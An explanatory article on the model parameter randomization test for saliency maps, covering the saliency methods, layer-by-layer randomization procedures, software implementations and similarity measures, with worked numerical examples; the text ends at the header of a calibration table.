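# The model parameter randomization test for saliency methods

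## What is a saliency map, and why check that it depends on the network's weights?

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input mattered for a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the map has a score for each pixel, and researchers usually display it as a heatmap next to the image. The model parameter randomization test checks the methods that produce these maps by replacing some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputing the map for the same image, and comparing the two maps. If the map has hardly changed, it cannot have been showing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test and reported that some widely used methods failed it.

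These networks are stacks of layers. The bottom layer takes in the pixel values, and each further layer takes in the outputs of the layer below it. The top layer gives one number per class, called a logit, which is a raw score that a final step converts to a probability. A unit inside a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. In most image networks, the sum then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(*z*, 0), which keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, a small block of weights slides across the whole image, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. The grid of responses to one block is called a feature map.

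The weights start out random, and training gradually changes them so that the network gets more of its labelled examples right. To decide which way to move a weight, the training software computes the derivative of the error with respect to that weight by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. Most saliency methods also use backpropagation, but they leave the weights unchanged and carry the derivative all the way back to the pixels.

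### What people use the maps for

People use saliency maps mostly for debugging, and in particular to find cues that a network should not be using. Accuracy is a poor way to catch these cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the validation and test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, so a network that exploits them still scores well. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there.

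In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used saliency maps to help find and reduce gender bias in a classifier. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image-search results for each word. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. The researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

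In a better-known case, a classifier learned to recognize horses by a watermark, which appears in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. The classifier failed once the watermark was gone, as *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named such classifiers after Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's cues.

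All of this assumes that the map reflects what the network computes. That is hard to establish, because nobody has a list of the pixels a network really used. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly that also gives high scores to the leaf under the insect. The network may use leaves as evidence for butterflies, or the map may be wrong. They reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of could separate a fault in the network from a fault in the method.

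In practice, people judged saliency maps by how they looked. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, inspected 200 images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, complain that most such analyses are still qualitative and done one image at a time.

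### The methods and their formulas

Adebayo and colleagues tested seven main methods. Below, *x* is the input, *S*(*x*) is the logit of the class under study, and *E*(*x*) is the saliency map.

**Gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear score, *S*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. There the size of each weight tells you how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

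$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A pixel's score is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs of the scores, which gives an absolute map, and for colour images they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Others keep the signs, which gives a signed map. This choice substantially affects the result of the randomization test.

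**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative itself jumps around. They moved an image along a path so short that its two ends looked identical to a person, and the derivatives for a single pixel still changed a lot. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image several times and average the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + g_1) + E(x + g_2) + \dots + E(x + g_N)}{N}$$

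Each *g* is a fresh array of Gaussian noise, and *N* is the number of noisy copies. *E* is usually the gradient but can be any of the other maps. In the SmoothGrad paper's examples, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. A variant called VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

**Gradient × input.** Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied each derivative by the value of its pixel (⊙ stands for multiplication element by element):

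$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Each score then estimates, to first order, how much the logit would fall if that pixel were set to zero. In a linear model, the score is exactly the pixel's contribution to the logit. The multiplication also makes the maps crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues warned that some of the crispness may come from the photograph itself. A sharp black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even when the gradient has none. A pixel whose value is zero also always scores zero, so if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball.

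**Integrated gradients.** A derivative only describes the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and that neighbourhood can be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). It rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, although the input plainly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their method picks a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, typically a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

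$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations per image. Integrated gradients and gradient × input are both input-multiplied methods, since the pixel's value (or its distance from the baseline) is a factor in the score.

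**Guided backpropagation.** Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass itself. Let *z* be the sum that entered a ReLU when the network processed the image, and *R* the derivative that arrives at that ReLU from above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes *R* on if *z* was positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. Guided backpropagation requires *R* to be positive as well:

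$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

Guided backpropagation uses a rule meant to keep only the evidence that raises the logit. The result is not a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged. The method was attractive because it gives very clean pictures, with outlines and textures that look almost drawn. The same rule also turned out to make the map largely insensitive to the upper layers.

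**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju and colleagues stopped the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer, where feature maps respond to things like object parts but still have a rough position in the image. The method first averages the derivative of the logit over all *Z* positions (*i*, *j*) of each feature map *A*ᵏ, which gives one importance number per feature map. Then it adds up the feature maps with those numbers as weights and sets negative totals to zero:

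$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a blurry patch over the region that supports the class. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map starts as a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which they enlarge to the size of the image.

**Guided Grad-CAM.** To get detail back, they multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map:

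$$E_{\text{guided}}(x) = E_{\text{CAM}}(x) \odot E_{\text{gbp}}(x)$$

In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM determines roughly where the map is bright and guided backpropagation supplies the lines. In one study, 43 crowd workers saw maps for images with two kinds of object and had to identify which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Selvaraju and colleagues also observed that guided backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for different classes, such as "cat" and "dog" on a photo of both animals. In hindsight, this suggested that the maps might depend little on the weights at the top of the network, which determine how the two logits differ.

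### The argument for the test

Adebayo and colleagues compared several of these maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no network, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. On a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and someone who expects the classifier to have used the bird will take the outline for confirmation. A plausible-looking map is therefore weak evidence of what the network used, and another check has to come first.

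The argument for the check they proposed is short:

1. Whatever a network learned from its training data is in its weights. The rest of it, the number and kind of layers and how they connect, was there before training began.
2. A map that shows what the network learned must therefore depend on the weights.
3. Random weights contain nothing learned.
4. So if a method gives the same map for the trained network and for a copy with random weights, the map does not show what the network learned.

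The smallest example in the paper is a model with two inputs and two weights, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so the gradient map is the weights themselves. Suppose training produces the weights (3, −1), and a random draw replaces them with (−0.2, 0.7). Both signs in the map flip and the second input now has the larger score, so the gradient passes the test.

A two-pixel edge detector gives both inputs the score |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. On the input (5, 2), it returns (3, 3) with the trained weights, the random ones, or any others. These scores may describe the image well, but they do not depend on *f*.

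Gradient × input is the awkward case. It gives (15, −2) before and (−1, 1.4) after. The map has changed, but each score is a product of one number from the network and one from the image, and randomizing the weights only touches the former. How much of a change to expect, and whether a viewer would notice it, depends on the image. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores on this model, and they add up to 13, which is *f*(5, 2), as completeness requires. (Adebayo and colleagues print the linear case with an extra factor of one half. That must be a slip, since the scores would then add up to 6.5.)

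Premise 2 allows some changes of weights to leave the map unchanged. Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a good method should then return the same map for both, a requirement they call implementation invariance. The test is compatible with this requirement because a network with random weights will practically never compute the same function as the trained one.

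Premise 1 allows for the possibility that the architecture alone affects a map. A convolutional network responds to local structure in images even before training. Adebayo and colleagues also cite work in which networks that started from random weights and were fitted to only a single image could remove noise or fill in missing parts. A map that survives randomization may therefore still reflect how the architecture alone responds to an image. They accept this, but add that such a map should be used only where knowledge of the architecture is enough. That knowledge is not enough to find a watermark that the network learned to use in training.

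### A check for unwanted invariances

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by four of the same six researchers, considered only sensitivity to the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* makes a more general argument. Every method has invariances, meaning changes to the network or the data that leave its maps unchanged. Some are harmless and some, like implementation invariance, are desirable. But if a method has an invariance that is incompatible with the task, one can reject it for that task without knowing what a correct map would look like. This makes the approach practical, since nobody has correct maps to compare against.

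Whether failing the test matters depends on what the saliency method is used for. Adebayo and colleagues say a method that fails is inadequate for three tasks: debugging the network, explaining the relationship it learned between inputs and outputs, and finding outliers in the data. They do not claim that such a method is useless for everything. Someone who only wants a tidy outline of the object in a photograph can still use a method whose maps don't depend on the weights.

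The test can also only rule a method out for a task, not certify it, since a map that scrambled the weights into meaningless scores would change under randomization too. Adebayo and colleagues called their tests sanity checks to perform before deploying a method, and hoped the paper would be a stepping stone to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods." The test is now a standard part of evaluating explanation methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such evaluations, classifies it under fidelity and states the inference a bit more cautiously than the original paper, saying that an explanation that stays the same under randomization is "likely generic." In medical imaging, *RoentMod* (2025) cites maps that stay nearly identical after randomization as a reason to doubt the use of heatmaps for finding unwanted cues in X-ray models.

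People who describe the 2018 paper often conflate this test with the paper's data randomization test, which retrains the network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

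## How is the test carried out, layer by layer?

The quickest way to run the test is to randomize every weight at once and compare the saliency maps from before and after. Adebayo and colleagues did this with a network that estimates a child's age from skeletal X-rays. But in most of their experiments, they randomized the weights in stages and computed a new map after each stage, which also gives some idea of which part of the network a map depends on.

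### The procedure

For a network with *L* layers, the staged test goes like this:

1. Pick the images, and for each image pick the class whose logit the maps will explain.
2. Compute each image's map with the trained network and keep it as the reference.
3. Copy the network and overwrite the weights of one layer with random numbers. Do not retrain it.
4. Recompute the map for the same image and the same class, with the same settings of the saliency method.
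5. Score how similar the new map is to the reference map from step 2.
6. Move on to the next layer and repeat steps 3 to 5 until every layer has had its turn.

In cascading randomization, the layers you have already randomized stay random when you randomize the next one. In independent randomization, you restore the trained weights before randomizing the next layer, so only one layer is random at a time.

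Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the cascading version with a formula. With the class *y* and the network written out as arguments of the map *E*, it is

$$q_l = \rho\big(E(x, y; f),\; E(x, y; \hat f_l)\big), \qquad l = L, L-1, \dots, 1$$

Here *f* is the trained network, *f̂*ₗ is the same network with every layer from the top down to layer *l* randomized, and *ρ* is some measure of how similar two maps are.

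The test compares maps for the same class *y* in the original and randomized networks, which is easy to get wrong in code. A network with a random top layer usually gives its highest logit to a different class. Software that always explains the highest logit would then compare a map for "junco" with one for, say, "teapot", and the two could differ even if the method did not depend on the random weights.

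The settings in step 4 matter for a similar reason. Integrated gradients needs the same baseline each time. SmoothGrad needs the same noise arrays, because otherwise even two runs on the same untouched network give slightly different maps.

For a network randomized in *L* stages, the test computes *L* + 1 maps per image and requires no labels or training. A network randomized in 17 stages therefore requires 18 maps. Integrated gradients with 50 gradient evaluations per map would take 900 evaluations per image, which is practical for a few hundred images.

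### Cascading and independent randomization on four layers

One small network in the 2018 paper classifies images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. It has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, then a top layer with ten outputs. The pooling steps in between shrink the feature maps but have no weights to randomize.

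Let W₁ to W₄ be the trained weights from bottom to top, and R₁ to R₄ their random replacements. The networks are then:

| Stage | Cascading | Independent | Reverse cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | W₁ W₂ W₃ W₄ | W₁ W₂ W₃ W₄ | W₁ W₂ W₃ W₄ |
| 1 | W₁ W₂ W₃ R₄ | W₁ W₂ W₃ R₄ | R₁ W₂ W₃ W₄ |
| 2 | W₁ W₂ R₃ R₄ | W₁ W₂ R₃ W₄ | R₁ R₂ W₃ W₄ |
| 3 | W₁ R₂ R₃ R₄ | W₁ R₂ W₃ W₄ | R₁ R₂ R₃ W₄ |
| 4 | R₁ R₂ R₃ R₄ | R₁ W₂ W₃ W₄ | R₁ R₂ R₃ R₄ |

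The cascading and independent versions start with the same trained network. Both cascades end with the same fully random network, but the independent version always keeps the trained weights in three of the four layers.

It helps to specify which column of the table you mean. A reviewer of the 2018 submission by Adebayo and colleagues complained that the draft described the procedure in three ways, which correspond to the three columns. In one place, only a specific layer was random; in another, everything from the input up to that layer was; and in the figures, everything from the logits down to it was.

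**Cascading randomization** shows how many layers of the trained network, starting from the top, must be randomized before the map changes. If the map changes at stage 1, it depends on the top layer. If it changes only at stage 4, it stayed the same when every layer above the bottom one was randomized, so whatever it shows about the trained network was available from W₁ alone.

Hedström and colleagues tracked the accuracy of two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy dropped to about 0.001, which is chance level, as soon as they had randomized a single layer, whether they started from the top or the bottom. The stage number therefore doesn't measure how badly the network classifies. Later stages of a cascade leave the accuracy unchanged and remove the trained processing in the remaining layers. At stage 1 in the table, for example,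 the first three layers still turn the image into exactly the same features as before.

**Independent randomization** shows whether the map depends on a particular layer when the rest of the network is intact. Adebayo and colleagues added it to separate the influence of the lower layers from that of the higher layers, which a cascade alone cannot do.

### Why a cascade mixes up depth and damage

Each stage of a cascade randomizes a new layer and so also increases the number of random layers. If the saliency map stops resembling the original at stage 3, the cause may be that layer 2, the layer just randomized, is especially important to the map. It may also be that randomizing any three layers changes the map this much, while randomizing any two does not.

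A network with two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let its bottom layer multiply the inputs by *a*₁ and *a*₂, and let its top layer multiply the results by *b*₁ and *b*₂ and add them up:

$$f(x) = b_1 a_1 x_1 + b_2 a_2 x_2, \qquad E_{\text{grad}}(x) = (a_1 b_1,\; a_2 b_2)$$

Suppose training produces the weights (4, 1) in both layers, so the gradient map is (16, 1) and the first input ranks far above the second. Suppose also that the random draw for each layer is (1, 2).

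- With only the top layer random, the map is (4 × 1, 1 × 2) = (4, 2). The first input still ranks first.
- With only the bottom layer random, the map is (1 × 4, 2 × 1) = (4, 2), and again the first input ranks first.
- With both layers random, the map is (1 × 1, 2 × 2) = (1, 4), and the ranking flips.

In a cascade from the top, the ranking stays the same when the top layer is randomized and flips when the bottom layer is randomized too, which may suggest that the bottom layer determines the ranking. A cascade from the bottom may suggest that the top layer does. The two layers play identical roles in this network, and only the independent runs show that randomizing either one alone does not flip the ranking.

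The independent runs alone would also be misleading, because they suggest that the ranking depends on neither layer, while the fully random network shows that it depends on both together. A trained layer can preserve a pattern that a random layer elsewhere would otherwise scramble. This is a good reason to run both the cascading and independent versions and always include the fully random network.

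A cascade also can't show whether a saliency map depends on the lower layers once the map has turned into noise, which can happen as early as stage 1. Later stages then only replace one noisy map with another.

### Layers, blocks and the variables inside them

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the small network one layer at a time. Inception v3, the large network they used for photographs, consists mostly of blocks in which filters of several sizes work side by side. They randomized it one block at a time, in 17 phases. This makes sense because if only one of the parallel filters were random, the trained ones next to it would still pass their features to later layers. The result is coarser, however, since a change at one phase could come from any filter in the block.

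There is more in a block than filter weights. Each unit may also have a bias, a learned constant that the network adds to the sum. Inception v3 also uses batch normalization, a step that rescales each sum *z* before it goes on:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Training adjusts *γ* and *β* in the same way as the weights, and the software records the mean *μ* and variance *σ*² as running averages during training. These four quantities therefore carry information from the training data, while *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A network with random filters but its old batch-normalization values is not fully random, and the argument for the test assumes that nothing learned is left. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the filter weights, biases and batch-normalization variables of every block.

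Re-initializing these variables can mean resetting them to fixed values instead of random ones. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Random initialisation of densenet layers*, a user posted code that draws new convolutional weights at random but sets *γ* and *σ*² to one and *β* and *μ* to zero, the values that batch normalization has before training. With these values, the formula's output is practically equal to *z*, so the step no longer does anything.

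Drawing the batch-normalization variables at random has quite different effects. A *γ* drawn from a distribution centred on zero reverses the sign of about half the outputs. A variance drawn from the same distribution would be negative about half the time and have no real square root, so the code needs a separate rule for *σ*². The 2018 paper doesn't give one, so two people who both report re-initializing these variables may have tested rather different networks.

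Some layers can also be left unrandomized by accident. Renate, a library for retraining neural networks, re-initializes a model by calling a reset function in each of its parts. PyTorch's core layers have this function, but a custom layer may not, in which case Renate logs a warning. If the person running the test overlooks such a layer, it keeps its trained weights. Comparing every stored array before and after the reset reveals the mistake.

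### The distribution of the random weights

The same reviewer asked which initialization method the researchers had used, how much the results depended on it, and how they justified the choice if it differed from the method used in training. Another reviewer had also wondered which method they used and found it in the supplement.

Adebayo and colleagues state in their appendix that they drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its far tails cut off. For the small convolutional network, the mean was 0 and the standard deviation 0.01. They repeated the runs with a uniform distribution, in which all values within a range are equally likely, and report identical results. They do not discuss whether the distribution should match the one used to initialize the weights before training.

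A standard deviation of 0.01 is fairly small. The forum code uses Kaiming initialization, a common method that for ReLU networks sets the standard deviation to √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of inputs to each unit. Each unit in the bottom layer of the small network takes a 5 × 5 patch of a grey image as input, so *n* is 25 and the standard deviation is 0.28, or 28 times 0.01. In the top layer, *n* is 1,024 and the standard deviation is about 0.04.

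For gradient maps, the scale of the weights often makes no difference. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number *c* multiplies every later sum by *c*, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*). The same units stay active, so every entry of the gradient is also multiplied by *c*. The map has the same pattern at a different brightness, and normalizing it removes that difference.

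Biases weaken this argument, especially for independent randomization, where the layers above the random one keep biases that training fitted to weighted sums of a certain size. If the random weights are far too small, these biases outweigh the signal from the image and largely determine which units are active. The map may then change because of the scale as well as the loss of the learned pattern. In a cascade from the top, the layers above are also random, and if their biases start at zero, the scale again affects only the brightness of the gradient map. The reviewer's question therefore needs a separate answer for each version of the test, and repeating the run at a few different scales would be an easy way to get one.

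### How many images and how many draws

Each image grid in the 2018 paper shows the results for a single photograph (a junco, an ear of corn, a dog) across the 17 phases. This illustrates the test well, but one photograph is a small sample. Hedström and colleagues used 1,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also used 1,000 ImageNet images for one experiment and 300 for others.

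Using more images does not make up for having only one set of random weights, because every image goes through the same random network, and any quirk of that network affects every score in the average. In the linear model with trained weights (3, −1), if each random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, a draw matches both signs a quarter of the time, and the signed gradient map then looks more stable than it is. With thousands of pixels, a full match by chance is practically impossible, but the similarity score will still vary somewhat between draws. Adebayo and colleagues do not report how many draws they made. Anyone running the test can repeat it with several random seeds and report the spread.

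### From the top or from the bottom

Adebayo and colleagues normally randomized the layers starting from the top. The reviewer who had asked about initialization also asked what would happen if they started from the bottom, and whether the top layer would still matter most. The appendix contains a panel labelled "Reverse Cascading Randomization", but the paper does not discuss it.

Hedström and colleagues ran their main experiments from the bottom up because, in a top-down run, the trained lower layers still pass their usual features to the random layers above. This can limit how much the map changes. The order also affects the scores. Hedström and colleagues point out that a simpler way to avoid the problem is to compare the trained network only with a fully random one. This takes two maps per image instead of *L* + 1 but gives no information about individual layers.

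One variant of the test, for gradient-based methods, leaves all the weights unchanged. It inserts a vector of random activations at a chosen layer, which cuts the connection between the layers on either side. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists this variant in its online catalogue of evaluation methods accompanying *Unifying VXAI*, along with the whole-network, single-layer, top-down and bottom-up versions.

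### What the software does

Adebayo and colleagues published code with separate notebooks for cascading and independent randomization, for both the small network on MNIST and Inception v3. They describe the code as mostly for illustration and refer users to newer packages.

One such package, Xplique, runs a much shorter test by default than the one in the 2018 paper. According to its *Model Randomization Metric* page, the software copies the network, randomizes the top 25% of its layers starting from the output, compares the new map with the original by Spearman correlation, and averages the result over all images. On the four-layer network, 25% is one layer, so the default run covers only stage 1 of the cascade. A method whose maps depend only on the lower layers would get a bad score, although its maps would change in a full run. The user can set a different stopping point, as a fraction,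 a number of layers or a layer name, and can reverse the order. The random seed is 42 by default, which makes the result reproducible but bases it on a single random draw.

Quantus, a library of evaluation metrics for explanation methods, works with both PyTorch and TensorFlow networks. Its model wrapper includes a generator that supplies the randomized networks, so the user does not have to write the overwriting step. Hedström and colleagues used Quantus for their experiments and added two variants of the test to it. Smooth MPRT averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and they recommend 50 copies, which multiplies the computing time accordingly. Efficient MPRT uses only the original network and the fully random one. (MPRT is their abbreviation for the model parameter randomization test.)

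Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend including a random explanation as a control. A map of pure noise doesn't depend on the network, yet it changes completely at every stage if the software draws fresh noise each time. The guidelines also warn that Quantus' versions of published metrics may differ from the originals and have not been verified by the original researchers. A score from Quantus or Xplique is therefore hard to compare with the 2018 results unless it comes with the order, the stopping point and the list of randomized variables.

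## How is a change in the map measured, and what counts as passing?

Adebayo and colleagues judged the change in a saliency map by eye and with four similarity measures. For the visual comparison, they drew each map as an absolute map and as a signed map, which shows positive and negative scores in different colours. The four measures are Spearman correlation on absolute maps, Spearman correlation on signed maps, SSIM (structural similarity index) and HOG similarity. These measures can give very different results for the same pair of maps, so whether a method appears to pass can depend on which one you use.

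### Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. Sort the pixels of map *A* from the lowest score to the highest and give each pixel its position in that order as a rank, from 1 to *n*. Do the same for map *B*. The Spearman correlation is the covariance of the two sets of ranks, divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_A, R_B)}{\sigma_{R_A}\,\sigma_{R_B}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

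The second form holds when no pixels tie, and *d* is the difference between a pixel's two ranks. The result is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The correlation depends only on the order of the pixels' scores, so doubling every score in one map doesn't change it. Pixel positions don't affect it either, so scrambling both maps in the same way would make the bird unrecognizable but leave the correlation exactly the same. Faint pixels count as much as bright ones, so the correlation depends mainly on the thousands of pixels outside the few brightest spots, which are what a viewer mostly looks at.

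A pixel with a strongly negative score ranks at the bottom of a signed map but near the top of an absolute map. Comparing signed maps therefore measures whether the same pixels still count for or against the class, while comparing absolute maps measures only whether the same pixels still have large scores.

### An example with five pixels

Take an input of five pixels, (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). Suppose the gradient is (1, 1, −1, 1, −1) with the trained weights and (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) after randomization. Gradient × input then gives these maps:

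| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map before | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Map after | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Signed rank before | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Signed rank after | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| *d*² | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so on the signed maps

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{5 \times 24} = 0$$

If you drop the signs, both maps become (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), so every *d* is zero and the correlation is 1. The same randomization appears to remove all agreement between the maps if you keep the signs and to change nothing if you drop them.

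Four of the five gradients changed sign, so the network now responds to those pixels in the opposite direction. The absolute maps still agree because every gradient here has size 1, so the input alone determines how the pixels rank. In a real network the gradients also vary in size, so the maps would agree less than perfectly, but the input is still a factor in both. The later dispute over whether integrated gradients passed the test was largely about this choice between signed and absolute maps.

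### SSIM and HOG similarity

SSIM is a score for comparing two images. The software moves a small window across both maps, computes a score for each position and averages the scores. Adebayo and colleagues used a window of 5 × 5 pixels. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a formula for one window that multiplies two factors:

$$\text{SSIM} = \ell \times s, \qquad \ell = \frac{2\,\bar A\,\bar B + c}{\bar A^2 + \bar B^2 + c}, \qquad s = \frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A, B) + k}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B) + k}$$

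Here *Ā* and *B̄* are the two maps' mean scores in the window, var is the variance, and cov is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants *c* and *k* depend on the range of possible scores and keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The first factor compares the maps' average scores. The second compares their patterns. It is near 1 if the scores rise and fall together by the same amount, near 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one map is high where the other is low.

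If you treat the five pixels as one window and leave out the constants, the first factor is 0.72 and the second is −0.19 for the signed maps, so their SSIM is about −0.14. The absolute maps are identical, so their SSIM is 1.

Unlike Spearman correlation, SSIM depends on the scale of the scores. If map *B* is map *A* with every score doubled, each factor falls to 0.8 and SSIM to 0.64. SSIM also gives a score of 1 to any window in which both maps are blank, because only the constants are left in each factor. Two maps that are blank over most of the photograph can therefore score high even if they differ elsewhere.

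SSIM can also be misleading on signed maps because it was designed for ordinary images, whose brightness is never negative. Suppose a window contains only positive scores in one map and the same scores with a minus sign in the other. Both factors are then close to −1, so their product is close to +1, which indicates near-perfect agreement even though every sign is reversed.

HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) similarity compares the edges in two maps. "Gradient" here means a change in brightness across the map, not a derivative of the network. The method divides each map into square cells, 16 × 16 pixels in the 2018 experiments, and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell. The similarity is the Pearson correlation, computed without ranks, between the two maps' sets of edge strengths.

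A map that still outlines the object will have a high HOG similarity with the original, even if the scores inside the outline have changed a lot. The usual version of HOG also treats a change from dark to bright the same as one from bright to dark, so flipping every sign in a map would leave its HOG similarity with the original at 1, while the signed Spearman correlation would fall to −1.

Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG similarity on signed maps, and only for ImageNet. They considered these measures suited to natural images and wanted to avoid the somewhat artificial structure of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. The only numerical evidence for the small networks is therefore the two Spearman correlations.

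### Scaling the maps to the range from −1 to 1

Before comparing or displaying the maps, Adebayo and colleagues normalized them to the range from −1 to 1. They don't give the formula, and later accounts disagree about it. According to Binder and colleagues, they divided each map by a statistic based on its largest absolute value. According to Hedström and colleagues, they used the minimum and the maximum. Written out, the two procedures would be

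$$A_{\text{abs}} = \frac{A}{\max|A|}, \qquad A_{\text{range}} = 2\,\frac{A - \min A}{\max A - \min A} - 1$$

The first formula keeps zero at zero, so no score changes sign. The second generally moves zero to another value. Neither changes how the pixels rank, so the signed Spearman correlation is the same with either.

For absolute maps, the choice of formula matters because Adebayo and colleagues describe normalizing the maps before taking absolute values. With the first formula, the five-pixel example still gives an absolute correlation of 1. With the second, the maps become (1, 0.75, −1, 0.25, −0.5) and (1, −1, 0.56, −0.56, 0.11). Their absolute values rank the pixels differently, and the correlation is only 0.49. The first formula seems more likely, since the second moves zero, and a picture with separate colours for positive and negative scores then makes little sense.

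Dividing by the largest absolute value has a drawback of its own. A single extreme pixel sets the scale for the whole map, and in a noisy map the size of that pixel is largely a matter of chance. Binder and colleagues point out that the maximum of a random sample from, say, a normal distribution keeps growing as the sample gets larger and does not settle at a fixed value. They divide by the root mean square instead:

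$$A_{\text{rms}} = \frac{A}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_i^2}}$$

They chose this over the standard deviation because the standard deviation measures distance from the map's mean, which has no particular meaning for these methods, whereas a score of zero means that the pixel contributed nothing. They add that displaying a map requires scores within a fixed range, while comparing maps requires a scale that doesn't vary widely between networks.

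Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing can hide a method's distinctive properties, such as the completeness of integrated gradients, but argue that this doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. That is a fair reason to normalize maps for visual comparison, but a weaker one for normalizing them before computing SSIM, which depends on the scale.

### What the measures give for random noise

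To find out whether high values are meaningful, Adebayo and colleagues ran two calibration exercises. In the first, they computed gradient, integrated gradients and gradient × input maps for 50 images from the ImageNet validation set and compared each map with a mask of random Gaussian numbers. In the second, they compared pairs of random masks with each other.

| Comparison | Spearman, signed | Spearman, absolute | HOG similarity | SSIM |
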